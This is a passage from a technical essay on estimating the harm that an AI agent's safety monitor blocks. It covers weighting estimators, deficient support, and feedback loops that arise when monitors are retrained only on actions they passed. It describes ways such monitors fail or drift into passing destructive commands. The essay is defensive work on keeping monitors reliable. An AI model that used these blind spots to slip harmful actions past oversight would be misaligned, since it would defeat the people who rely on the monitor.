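When every blocked action has the same release probability, this estimate is the harmful share of the released actions times 300. It can't exceed 300, and at a 10% release probability its standard deviation is about 26 instead of 37, because it no longer matters whether 25 or 35 actions happened to run. The estimate is slightly biased, though the bias disappears as the log grows. It is undefined if nothing runs, which happens 5% of the time at a 1% release probability.

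*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, by Swaminathan and Joachims, gives a further reason to use this estimator when developers train a new rule on weighted data. Plain weighting gives a loss of zero to any rule that disagrees with every decision in the log, because no logged outcome counts towards it. A flexible learner can find such a rule and select it as if it were perfect. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. Developers can detect it by checking the average weight, which should be about one but is zero for such a rule.

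Clipping is a cruder remedy that caps every weight at some maximum. With a 1% release rate and a cap of 50 instead of the correct weight of 100, the standard deviation falls from 122 to 61, and the average estimate falls from 150 to 75. The typical error, which combines the spread and the bias, falls from 122 to 97, so clipping helps by the usual measure. But a team considering a looser monitor that released all 300 actions would, on average, underestimate the additional harm by half.

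Malmir and colleagues also clip their weights, and as a check they calculate an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few records carry most of the weight. For a monitor, this figure can be high even when the team has observed few blocked actions. With a 10% release, the team observes about 9,730 actions and the effective sample size is about 7,900, but everything the team knows about the blocked actions comes from 30 of them.

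### Outcome models and the doubly robust estimator

Instead of weighting outcomes, a team can train a model m(X) to predict the probability of harm and add up its predictions over every proposed action, including the ones that never ran:

H = Σ m(Xᵢ)

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call this the direct method. It needs no propensities, and its variance is usually much lower than that of weighting. Its bias is the model's average error, which can be large. The model also learns mostly from the actions that are most common in the log, which for a monitor are the 9,700 passed actions whose outcomes the team already knows.

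In the earlier example, two models fitted the passed actions equally well, but one predicted 150 harmful actions among the 300 blocked and the other predicted 60. Retraining the second model on fresh passed data might give 58 or 63. These predictions would look precise because they barely change, but if the true number is 150, they would miss more than half of the harmful actions that were blocked.

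The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and corrects them wherever an outcome is available. If qᵢ is the propensity that the team believes action i had, then

H = Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Oᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / qᵢ ]

Let r be the true probability of harm and p the true propensity. On average the correction adds (p/q)(r − m), so the average error for an action is

(m − r)(1 − p/q)

This bias is zero if either the model or the propensity is right. The model that gives every blocked action a 20% chance of harm predicts 60 harmful actions. If 10% of blocked actions are released, the correction adds 90 on average and brings the estimate to 150, with a standard deviation of about 30.

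Suppose that users stop half of the released actions at random, and the team doesn't know. The true propensity is then 5%, but the team still uses 10%. Plain weighting gives 75 on average, the model alone gives 60, and the doubly robust estimate averages 105. The doubly robust estimate is still wrong, but it has the smallest error because its relative error is the product of the other two relative errors, and both are less than one.

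Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine standard classification data sets. For each example, they kept the feedback for one randomly chosen answer and hid the rest, so every answer had the same known chance of appearing. Weighting and the doubly robust method were both unbiased, but the doubly robust method varied less. The outcome model alone had a much larger bias. These conditions were favourable because the data sets had between 4 and 26 possible answers, so no propensity was below about 4%. Under a hard threshold, the correction never applies to blocked actions, so the doubly robust estimate for them is the outcome model's prediction.

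Malmir and colleagues train the outcome model mainly for the cases where the new policies would act, by giving more weight to logged records that resemble those policies' choices. With this weighting, they picked the best of several candidate policies more often, both on an advertising simulator and on production traffic. In the simulator, it helped most when the candidates differed greatly from the old system. They also measure the share of a candidate's choices that fall where the log has little or no data. With enough data, only the error from those choices remains, so they recommend a live test instead of an offline estimate when that share is large.

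### Judgements about actions that never ran

People or language models can read a blocked command and judge whether it would have done harm. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) uses such judgements to help train the outcome model, but uses only real outcomes in the correction term. If the propensities are known and positive, mistaken judgements can make the estimate more variable but can't bias it.

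Suppose reviewers read all 300 blocked commands and label 90% correctly. Using their labels as the model's predictions, together with a 10% release, reduces the estimate's standard deviation from 37 with plain weighting to about 16. If the reviewers called every command harmful, the estimate would still average 150, but its standard deviation would return to 37.

Xiang and colleagues study which judgements are worth collecting. The first judgement for a given kind of action helps only if its squared bias is small enough compared with the variance it removes, a condition that is harder to meet when many real outcomes are already available. Further judgements may keep helping, help only up to a point, help only in large batches, or do harm from the start. Opposite biases from two sources can partly cancel out. Choosing judgements this way reduced the mean squared error by about 21% in a simulated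 clinical task and 11% in an education task with labels from language models, compared with using no judgements.

Those gains are modest, and the guarantee against bias disappears under a hard threshold. The estimate for the blocked actions then consists of the reviewers' judgments, with no real outcomes to correct them, so it is only as reliable as the reviewers. This is a particular concern when the reviewer is another AI model.

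### Actions with no chance of running

When some propensities are zero, weighting still returns an estimate, with no warning that it may be biased. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the bias equals the missing outcomes' contribution to the true average, so weighting in effect counts every missing outcome as zero. They describe a log that violates positivity as having deficient support.

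An action that counts as zero in a harm estimate is treated as harmless. Suppose the team uses a log from a monitor with a hard threshold to estimate the harm from switching the monitor off. The 50 harmful actions that passed count once each, but the 150 that the monitor blocked count as zero, even though they would now run. The estimated harm is 50, the same as with the monitor on. A learner that was also rewarded for completed work would allow every action, and more data of the same kind would only increase its confidence in that policy.

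The team can use the average weight to measure how much of the evidence is missing. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that it falls short of one, on average, by exactly the share of the new policy's choices that the log doesn't support. If the new policy is to switch the monitor off, the average weight is 0.97, and the shortfall is the 3% of actions that the monitor blocked. The team can't use the shortfall to measure how much harm those actions would have caused.

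Sachdeva and colleagues compare several remedies:

- The new policy may never do anything that the old one never did. Monitors could then only become stricter, and a false alarm that the old monitor always raised would be permanent.
- The new policy may do such things, but the estimate fills in their outcomes, either with the worst possible value or with a model's prediction.
- The new policy may do such things only up to a fixed share of its decisions. A limit of 0.1% would let a new monitor release 10 unsupported actions in 10,000, so it could cause at most 10 harms that the log gave no warning of.

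Sachdeva and colleagues tested these methods on labelled photographs and card fraud records, setting every propensity below 1% to zero. Plain weighting did worse as support shrank. It did much worse still when they moved the rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0, although the task was the same. This is because a missing outcome counts as zero, which is the worst value on the first scale and the best on the second. Forbidding unsupported actions also did badly. The doubly robust method and the limit on unsupported decisions both did well, but the doubly robust method deteriorated when the outcome model had fewer features. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend the limit.

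I would be more cautious about applying that recommendation to safety, because it was evaluated on average performance. Ten unsupported releases can cause at most ten harms, but any one of them might be as severe as deleting everything.

 A limit on the number of releases needs a separate limit on what kind of action can be among them.

Some comparisons don't need the missing outcomes. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) compares rules for choosing an agent's tools and makes the new rule fall back on the old one's choice wherever the two differ and the log lacks support, so the unknown outcomes cancel out when the two rules are compared. Similarly, two monitors that both block all 300 actions can be compared exactly on the other 9,700, even though neither monitor's recall is known.

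The alternative is to collect the missing data. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) run live trials only on actions that the log doesn't cover. Old logs can also help if the threshold has moved. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers batches of data that together cover more actions than any one batch does. When the earlier team raised its threshold, 200 of the 300 actions that it used to block began to run, and 60 of them were harmful, four times the harm of a 10% random release. The 100 highest-scoring actions would still have no recorded outcomes. The pooled logs would also be misleading if the agent had changed in the meantime.

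### Tasks with many steps

All the calculations so far treat each action as a separate event. An agent's task may contain several steps that the monitor would block, and the final outcome appears only if all of them run. If the monitor releases each one independently with probability 0.1, a task with three such steps has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of running to the end. Its weight is therefore

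1 / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 1,000

Suppose 150 tasks would each end in harm after three such steps. There is an 86% chance that none reaches the end, in which case the team estimates zero harmful tasks. Otherwise it estimates 1,000 or more. The estimate's standard deviation is about 387, compared with 37 for 150 single actions at the same release rate. Sachdeva and colleagues note that the variance of such methods grows exponentially with the number of steps.

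A harm that occurs earlier needs a smaller weight, because only the releases before it matter. If the first released step does the damage, the weight is 10. The team can also study a narrower question by releasing one blocked step, keeping the monitor on for the rest of the task, and using a weight of 10 for whatever follows. This estimates the effect of one mistaken release by a working monitor, which may be what the team wants to know, but not what the agent would do without a monitor.

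To learn that, the team could switch the monitor off for the whole of a randomly chosen 10% of tasks. Every outcome in those tasks would have a weight of 10, however many steps they took. The estimate would be far more precise than with separate releases, because about 15 of the 150 harmful tasks would run to the end instead of 0.15. Weighting can't avoid this tradeoff between precision and harm, because a release rate low enough to stop almost every harmful plan that needs three blocked steps also leaves almost no completed ones in the logs.

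### A payment with three gates

Even an action that runs may never get a correct label. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, analyses this problem for the card company Mastercard. In the paper's example, a network handles a million payments in a month, of which 10,000 are fraudulent:

| What happens | Frauds | Frauds remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The network declines the payment | 4,000 | 6,000 |
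| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The label hasn't arrived when training starts | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| The label is wrong | about 200 | about 2,300 |

The resulting training data has a fraud rate of about 0.24% instead of 1%. Similarly, an agent's harmful action is labeled harmful in the training data only if the monitor passes it and someone notices the damage before the developers next retrain.

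Propensities multiply across these gates as they do across steps. In the example, 60% of frauds get through authorisation, two thirds of those are reported, and 62.5% of the reports arrive in time, so 25% of frauds pass all three gates. If every fraud had the same chances, each of the 2,500 labels would represent four frauds, for a total of 10,000. For the monitor, suppose people notice half of all harms and 80% of those come to light in time. Releasing 10% of blocked actions then gives each harmful one a 4% chance of being labelled, and the standard deviation rises from 37 to 60. This is easy to fix here because the team can investigate all 30 released actions closely instead of waiting for complaints.

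Dhama's sequential triply robust estimator applies the doubly robust idea at each gate. Let A, R and M equal 1 if the payment is authorised, if someone reports it and if the label arrives in time, and let e, r and d be the probabilities of passing each gate, given that it passed the ones before. The models μ₀, μ₁ and μ₂ predict fraud from what is known before authorisation, after authorisation and after reporting. The estimate for one payment is

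μ₀ + (A/e)(μ₁ − μ₀) + (AR/er)(μ₂ − μ₁) + (ARM/erd)(Y − μ₂)

Each term corrects the prediction before it, using payments that got one gate further. A separate adjustment for wrong labels replaces Y and requires an estimate of how often labels are wrong. The result, averaged over all payments, approaches the true fraud rate if, at each gate, either the probability or the corresponding predictions are right. An organisation that knows its authorisation rule well but understands reporting badly can therefore rely on the probability at the authorisation gate and the predictions at the reporting gate.

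The paper contains proofs and worked numerical examples but no test on real payments. Dhama says direct validation isn't possible because nobody knows the truth about declined payments, and suggests indirect checks, such as whether the weighted sample resembles the whole stream.

The estimator also needs both positivity and independence at the authorisation gate and, as with a monitor, a fixed threshold can't provide both. Dhama acknowledges that if an issuer always declines a certain kind of payment, no estimator can recover the fraud rate for those payments from the data, and the method relies on the outcome model's extrapolation. Dhama considers independence most plausible when the recorded features include the fraud score and everything else the rule uses. Those features would fully determine a fixed rule's decision, so the estimator needs real randomness in the authorisation decision.

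The assumption about reporting seems even less plausible to me. It requires payments with the same features to be fraudulent equally often whether or not anyone reports them, yet people report payments mainly because they are fraudulent. An agent's actions raise the same problem, since hardly anyone reports a command that worked. A random audit of unreported actions would directly measure how much their rate of harm differs from that of reported ones.

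### When the decision depends on the outcome

Some statistical methods allow the chance of observation to depend on the outcome itself. Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback*, develop one for decisions such as bank loans, where a rejected applicant has no repayment record. They argue that the outcome of a rejected loan is undefined and not merely hidden, so they value a decision rule only by the results of what it approves:

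V(π) = E[Y(1) π(X)]

Here Y(1) is the outcome if the loan goes ahead, and π(X) is the probability that the rule approves it. If the outcome is harm, this is the average harm, per proposed action, that a monitor would let through, which the weighting formula also estimates.

This method weights each approved case by the inverse of its chance of approval given both its features and its outcome. In the earlier example, a user approved 80 of 100 branch deletions, 4 of them harmful, and refused 20, of which 15 would have been harmful. A harmful deletion had a 4 in 19 chance of approval, so each of the 4 approved ones counts as 4.75. This gives a total of 19, which matches the number of harmful deletions among all 100 requests.

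The log doesn't contain the figure of 4 in 19, so Chu and colleagues estimate it using a shadow variable, which is related to the outcome but unrelated to the decision once the outcome and the other features are known. Suppose the repository records whether someone else edited each branch recently, and the user doesn't see this. Among the approved deletions, three quarters of the harmful ones and one quarter of the harmless ones involve such edits. If the edits are related to the user's decisions only through the harm, the same proportions hold among the refusals. If 12 or 13 of the 20 refused branches have recent edits, then about 15 of the 20 deletions would have been harmful.

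The real estimate would be very rough, with only 4 harmful approvals to learn from. A variable that fits the definition is also hard to find. For auto mode, the agent's explanations might fit, because they may reveal harm and the classifier never reads them. But Chu and colleagues also assume that every case has a chance of approval strictly between zero and one, whatever its outcome. Human approvals may satisfy this because people are inconsistent, but a classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't unless its developers make it approve some cases it would otherwise block.

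## What happens when the monitor is retrained on what it passed

The estimates so far all come from one log, collected under one monitor. Developers usually retrain more than once, and each version of the monitor selects the training data for the next. With repeated retraining, some errors shrink, some persist and some grow, depending largely on whether an error adds outcomes to the log that would reveal it.

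### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the standard theory of repeated retraining. It starts from a distribution map, which takes a model and returns the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once someone deploys that model. For a monitor, the cases are the actions an agent proposes, and they may change when the monitor does. Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution that results from deploying it, and ℓ the loss, a measure of prediction error. Retraining then means

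θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues use the term "repeated risk minimisation" for repeatedly retraining a model on the data that results from using its previous version. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its own use gives the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction shifts the coin. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, retraining moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at 0.25, where the predictions match the outcomes they cause. But the lowest loss after deployment is at θ = 0.33, because a larger θ makes the coin easier to predict. A stable model is therefore not always the best one, although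 they prove that the two are close when the feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved.

Their main theorem says when retraining settles down. If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces from θ, then

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, β how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and γ how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If εβ/γ is less than one, each retraining multiplies the parameters' distance from a single stable point by εβ/γ or less. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails.

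A hard threshold can break the conditions. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. With repeated retraining, the prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A monitor behaves like this if its developers record every blocked action as having caused no harm. The first version blocks a destructive command, so the developers log it as having done no damage. The second version is trained on that log, so it treats the command as safe and lets it through.

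*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the convergence result to models whose loss isn't convex in their parameters, which matters because learned monitors are usually neural networks. The result still requires that small changes in predictions cause only small changes in the data. A blocking monitor may well violate this, because moving one action's score from 0.39 to 0.41 can decide whether a database is deleted. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that retraining can quickly destabilise when the distribution map isn't continuous.

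### Retraining on accepted cases only

These theorems assume that developers see the outcome of every case. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption. Its main application is lending, where a high score is good and the lender sees repayment only on loans it grants. A granted loan corresponds to an action the monitor passes, and repayment corresponds to that action being harmless.

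They use an example with only two types of case to show how badly retraining can go. Type +1 makes up 10% of the population and type −1 the other 90%. Every case would turn out well. The model has one parameter, θ, which can range from 0 to some limit B. It gives type +1 a probability σ(θ) of a good outcome and type −1 a probability σ(−θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and it accepts a case if the probability is at least ½.

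With every outcome visible, the average loss is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−θ)

The slope of this is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is positive throughout the allowed range, so the best choice is θ = 0. That model gives both types a probability of ½ and accepts everyone.

Suppose the lender starts with any θ above zero, however small. The model then puts type −1's chance of repaying below ½, so the lender rejects that type. The lender sees repayment outcomes only for type +1, whose members all repay, and the loss on those cases is log(1 + e^−θ). This loss keeps falling as θ grows, so retraining pushes θ to B, where it stays. If B is 5, the model now gives type −1 a 0.7% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 100%. This is the largest error the parameter range allows, and it arises without any change in the population.

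For a monitor, type −1 might be commands that touch files outside the project. If the first version rates these commands as slightly suspicious, the second version will rate them as almost certainly harmful, even though nobody has seen one run.

The example proves that this can happen, but it relies on a very rigid model. With only one parameter, evidence that type +1 is safe must raise the estimated risk of type −1. A model with a separate term for the overall rate could instead estimate that everything is safe. The filtered data don't determine the direction of the error.

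### A worst-case loss for the missing outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues propose to keep the rejected cases in the training data and assume the worst about them, within limits. Let g be the unknown probability that a rejected case would turn out well, and suppose that it lies between l and u. If L₁ is the model's loss when the case turns out well and L₀ its loss when it doesn't, the expected loss is

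L₀ + g(L₁ − L₀)

This is a straight line in g, so its largest value is at one end of the interval, either l or u. Taking the larger of the two directly would put a kink in the loss, so they use a smooth upper bound:

L₀ + log( e^{l(L₁ − L₀)} + e^{u(L₁ − L₀)} )

Accepted cases keep their ordinary loss because their outcomes are known. Without outside knowledge, l is 0 and u is 1, the same starting point as Manski's worst-case bounds.

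Applying this to the two-type example with l = 0 and u = 1 removes the false certainty. The answer moves from B to θ = log(10/9), or about 0.105, which is close to the correct value of 0. But the model still gives type −1 a 47% chance of a good outcome, which is below ½, so it still rejects 90% of the population and none of its decisions change.

It also protects against the worst prediction error, while a safety team needs protection against the worst harm. When nothing is known about an unlabelled case, the model minimises its worst-case loss by predicting a probability of 0.5, because that prediction is never very wrong. A monitor with a threshold of 0.4 would then keep blocking the action, and one with a threshold of 0.6 would release it, however destructive it might be.

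For a logistic model, one round of retraining with this loss differs from retraining with full labels by at most

(R/γ) × average of (1 − O)(u − l)

where R is the greatest length of a feature vector and O is 1 for accepted cases. The average is small if the model rejects few cases or if the limits on them are tight. A monitor that blocks 3% of actions and knows nothing about them has an average of 0.03. If its developers know each harm rate to within 20 points, the average is 0.006. Over many rounds, the distance from the stable point ends up no greater than κ/(1 − η), where κ is the largest one-round gap and η is the factor εβ/γ from before. With η at 0.9, small gaps can add up to ten times their size. Valdrighi and colleagues don't prove that their procedure converges, only that it stays within this distance. The bound may be loose in practice because it divides by γ, and in their experiments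 γ came from a penalty on large parameters with a weight of only 0.01.

The limits l and u can tighten with experience if, as in Khan and colleagues' approach, there is a limit on how fast risk changes between similar cases. If Lₓ is the most that the probability of a good outcome can change per unit of distance, the width of the interval for a rejected case is at most 2Lₓ times the distance to the nearest case that any earlier model accepted. This bound helps a monitor whose threshold has varied. It also assumes that harm rates are the same under every model, or that developers can bound how much they change, which is a demanding assumption if they replace the agent every few months.

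### The lending simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lender with 100,000 applicants a round for 400 rounds. They used data from the credit-scoring company FICO for the initial credit scores and repayment rates. The lender used logistic regression, accepted anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%, and was penalized if average scores differed between Black and white applicants. After each round, an applicant's credit score rose if that person was more likely than not to repay, and fell otherwise. The higher the model's prediction, the larger the change.

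The average interval for rejected applicants quickly narrowed from the full range (0 to 1) to a width of about 0.1, and ended at 0.08, between repayment rates of 16% and 24%. The model finished 0.212 from the stable solution, which the team found by running a lender that saw every outcome.

The model retrained only on accepted applicants ended farther away. Adding the accepted applicants from earlier rounds made almost no difference, because the same kind of filter had chosen them. A doubly robust estimator diverged, probably because the team had to use the model's own predicted probability in place of a real propensity.

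These results assume that the lender knows Lₓ, which was 0.15. The lender can't work out Lₓ from accepted cases alone, so the team also tried wrong values and an estimated one.

| Value of Lₓ used | Distance from the stable solution | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.15) | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 50% too high | 0.282 | 0.336 |
| 50% too low | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| Estimated from 2,000 random acceptances (0.287) | 0.363 | 0.337 |

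Setting the value too low gave the best result but removed the guarantee, because the true repayment rate might then lie outside the limits. The loss barely changes across the table, so distance from the stable solution is a poor guide to how much the errors hurt this lender. With stronger feedback, a rival method matched the loss of the lender with full information, although it was farther from the stable solution.

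The last row matters most for safety. To use the method without expert knowledge of Lₓ, the lender accepted 2,000 applicants regardless of their scores. If the team in the running example let 2,000 randomly chosen proposals run, about 60 would be actions that its monitor blocks, and about 30 of those would be harmful. Worst-case training makes better use of scarce outcomes, but it still requires some from above the threshold.

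### Kinds of action that never come back

In the two-type example, one type disappears from the data for good. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) calls this censoring, meaning that without intervention the system never again observes an outcome for cases with certain features, however often people retrain it. Censoring isn't always a mistake, since some of those cases may deserve rejection, but the data can't show whether they do.

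In one simulation, a lender retrained over 12 rounds with 100 new applicants in each. One group made up 15% of the population, and the starting data included no members of that group who had repaid. In the basic version, the lender approved 0% of the group over the whole run. A lender that started with representative data approved 58.6% of the group.

Ordinary tests made the damaged system look slightly better. Chien and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one. In one comparison, the censoring lender scored 0.811 on the data it had collected, and the representative lender scored 0.795. On an unbiased sample, the censoring lender scored 0.660 and the representative lender 0.756.

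Mislabelling can cause the same problem as the gap in the starting data. In a small worked example, 70% of a group would repay, but the records wrongly list 40% of those repayments as defaults. The apparent repayment rate falls to 42%, below the 50% cut-off, so the lender stops approving the group and no longer collects the records that might correct the error. A shift in one group's features had the same result in the simulations.

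A one-time tightening of the approval rule in the first round also led every later model to reject the group. This is probably the most likely way for this to happen to a monitor. After an incident, a team might block every command that resembles the one responsible. If the team later retrains the monitor on what passed while that rule was in force, the new monitor will have no harmless examples of such commands and may keep blocking them after the rule is lifted.

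Chien and colleagues also let rejected applicants change some of their features and apply again, much as a coding agent can propose a safer action after a block. When the changes improved applicants' actual chance of repayment, approvals for the excluded group rose from 0% to 41.6%, and true AUC rose from 0.671 to 0.727. When the changes affected only the prediction, true AUC rose only from 0.697 to 0.707. An agent's second attempts may therefore bring a neglected kind of task back into the data, but they show only what the revised action did. The original action remains untested.

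### Estimates that drift downwards

Cloud computing has a similar loop in which the error grows by itself. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) studies an operator that forecasts demand for computing capacity and provides the amount it forecasts. If demand exceeds capacity, the operator learns only that there was a shortage, not its size.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, so the average is 50, and the operator correctly provides 50. It measures demand fully only on days when demand is 50 or less, and those days average 25. If it retrains on those days alone, it will provide 25, then 12.5, and keep halving towards zero. If it gives half the weight to old records from before any shortages, the next forecast is 37.5, then 34.4, and it settles at 33.3, so the old records limit the drift but don't prevent it. Chen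 and colleagues prove that, in general, the forecast drifts down even when it starts at the correct value and the training data includes complete historical records.

Passed actions give a monitor the same kind of bias, because they contain too little harm. An operator that underestimates demand provides less and so hides more of it, but a monitor that underestimates harm blocks less, so more of the harm appears in the data it is retrained on. A monitor's errors reinforce themselves when it overestimates the harm in some kind of action, because it then blocks all of those actions and gets no data that would correct the estimate.

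### Looking only where trouble is expected

The loop changes again if people check only what the monitor flags. The monitor then gets more evidence about the actions it flags and none about the rest. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop using a model of coloured balls drawn from an urn.

In this model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour and return the ball. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in the first neighbourhood and 11% of the time in the second. A fair division would send 52% of patrols to the second, but its share of patrols approaches 100% with probability one. If the rates are equal,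 the long-run division is random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with figures for drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California. Based on the true crime rates, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the busier area, but the simulation sent 100% there. Including residents' reports reduced the distortion, since these don't depend on where police patrol. When reports and crimes discovered by police are weighted equally, the formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols. That result assumes residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

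The remedy is to discount crimes found in places the police visit often. If patrols go to one area 90% of the time, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they find there, or weight each one by the inverse of the visiting rate, which is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator again. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, this brought the predictions back to roughly the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

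Much of the runaway comes from counting crimes without recording visits. If a safety team logs how many actions of each kind its reviewers opened, it can divide the number of harms found by the number of actions opened and avoid mistaking heavy reviewing for heavy harm. The same mistake returns if the team trains the monitor on flagged harms as positive examples and treats every unopened action as harmless. The monitor then learns to predict harm where reviewers have already looked, and sends them back there.

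### How calibration drifts

Retraining can also damage the meaning of the scores. Suppose the actions in the running example have these scores, with the threshold at 0.4.

| Score | Actions | Harmful | True harm rate | Harm rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 9,000 | 6 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 450 | 9 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 150 | 15 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
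| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 66 | 44% | unknown |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 84 | 56% | unknown |

The top two rows of scores have no outcome data. In the rows below, the team notices that the scores are too high, since actions scored around 0.35 are harmful only 20% of the time. It decides to recalibrate by fitting a curve that converts each score into the observed harm rate.

The curve has data only up to 0.4, but the monitor will apply it to every action. A common method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls, and software often holds it flat beyond the last data point. Every action that used to score above 0.4 then gets a corrected score of 0.2. If the team leaves the threshold at 0.4, the monitor no longer blocks anything, so all 300 actions run and 150 of them do harm.

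A straight line through the last two visible rows does better. It reaches 40% at an old score of 0.55, so the effective threshold moves from 0.4 to 0.55. If the scores are evenly spread, about 112 more actions run, and about 50 of them are harmful, which doubles the misses. As with the two models earlier, we couldn't distinguish the two curves by testing on passed actions.

The next result depends on which data the team keeps. After the flat curve releases everything, the log contains the two groups' true rates, 44% and 56%. A new curve puts both groups above 0.4, and the monitor blocks them again. If the team then discards the older log, the top rows are empty again and the next recalibration releases everything, as in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0. Neither curve changes the order of the scores, so the team could avoid this alternation by leaving the threshold where it was on the old scale. That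 doesn't work if the team retrains the model itself, because retraining also changes the order.

The threshold can also drift towards more blocking. Suppose the team promises that at most 0.4% of passed actions will be harmful, and the current rate is 50 in 9,700, or 0.52%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 brings it to 30 in 9,600, or 0.31%, which the team can verify from the log. But the monitor now blocks actions scored between 0.3 and 0.4, so the log won't record their outcomes either. If a better agent later makes those actions harmless, the log won't show it.

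Allowing for sampling error when setting the threshold helps with part of this. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested gates that handle confident cases alone and are meant to guarantee a set accuracy on them. Thresholds based on the best estimate of accuracy missed that level in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that allows for sampling error met it in all of them. The test data in those evaluations resembled the calibration data. When they calibrated one model in English and tried it in 51 other language settings, it met a 95% accuracy target in only 8. Under drift that made the model worse, rechecking the threshold in each period met the target most often. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) similarly calls for newly labelled traffic after a drift alarm, before a safety classifier's update goes live. Both approaches need labels from the current stream,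 and a monitor's own log has labels only for cases below the threshold.

Recalibrating on filtered data worked poorly in Chen and colleagues' simulations, which replayed records of computing demand from Alibaba's cloud service. They replaced part of their system with conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from past forecast errors. On one record, the average error rose from 0.0104 to 0.0637, on a scale where capacity runs from 0 to 1. They attribute the rise to setting the margin from filtered errors. The replacement also skipped a stage of advance training, but removing that stage alone raised the error only to 0.0118, so their explanation is plausible.

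### When the loop corrects itself

The flat curve did correct itself after 150 harmful actions, which is the best argument for worrying less about retraining on passed data. A monitor that forgets how to recognise some harm will start passing it, the harm will appear in the log, and the next version will learn to block it again. Misses should therefore fade over many rounds. This process doesn't correct false alarms, because they add no such evidence to the log. That is why the excluded group in Chien and colleagues' simulations stayed excluded.

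The argument works only if somebody notices the harm and the label arrives before the next retraining. It fails completely where people review only flagged actions and count the rest as harmless. Every miss then enters the training data labelled as safe, and the monitor becomes more confident in the mistake with each retraining.

Even when the correction works, a lot of damage can happen first. Suppose a kind of harm occurs once in 10,000 actions, and the monitor needs ten labelled examples to relearn it. Then ten harmful actions have to run, over about 100,000 proposals. If people notice only half of them, 20 have to run. Once the monitor blocks that harm again, no new examples arrive. A team that trains only on recent data will eventually drop the ten old ones, and the monitor may forget the harm again and need as many new examples to relearn it. This might be acceptable for a command that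 breaks a test build, but a command that erases a production database may leave nothing to protect by the time the monitor has relearned. Rare harms are also the easiest to forget, because the training data contain so few examples of them.

Medicine has a version of this problem in which outcomes are visible but altered by treatment. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, consider risk scores that prompt doctors to act. If the action works, the patients do well, and a new score fitted to their records underestimates their risk without treatment. The paper illustrates this with influenza vaccination. Widespread vaccination makes the disease look mild, so someone who took the new figures at face value could conclude that people no longer need the vaccine.

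Suppose a patient's risk without treatment is 60%, and a predicted risk of ρ leads to enough care to reduce the real risk to 0.6(1 − ρ). The first score is 60%, so the risk falls to 24%. Retraining on that outcome lowers the score to 24%, so the patient gets less care and the risk rises to 46%. With further retraining, the score moves to 46%, 33% and 40%, and eventually settles at 37.5%. At that point it correctly predicts what happens when doctors use it, but does not show the 60% risk that made care necessary. Liley and colleagues prove that the scores settle like this if the response to them is mild enough, and otherwise tend towards alternating permanently between two values. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can make it perform worse after deployment.

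The same applies to a monitor that returns warnings to an agent or asks a user to confirm. If people and agents respond sensibly to the warnings, the actions that run will be mostly harmless, and a monitor retrained on those actions may stop warning.

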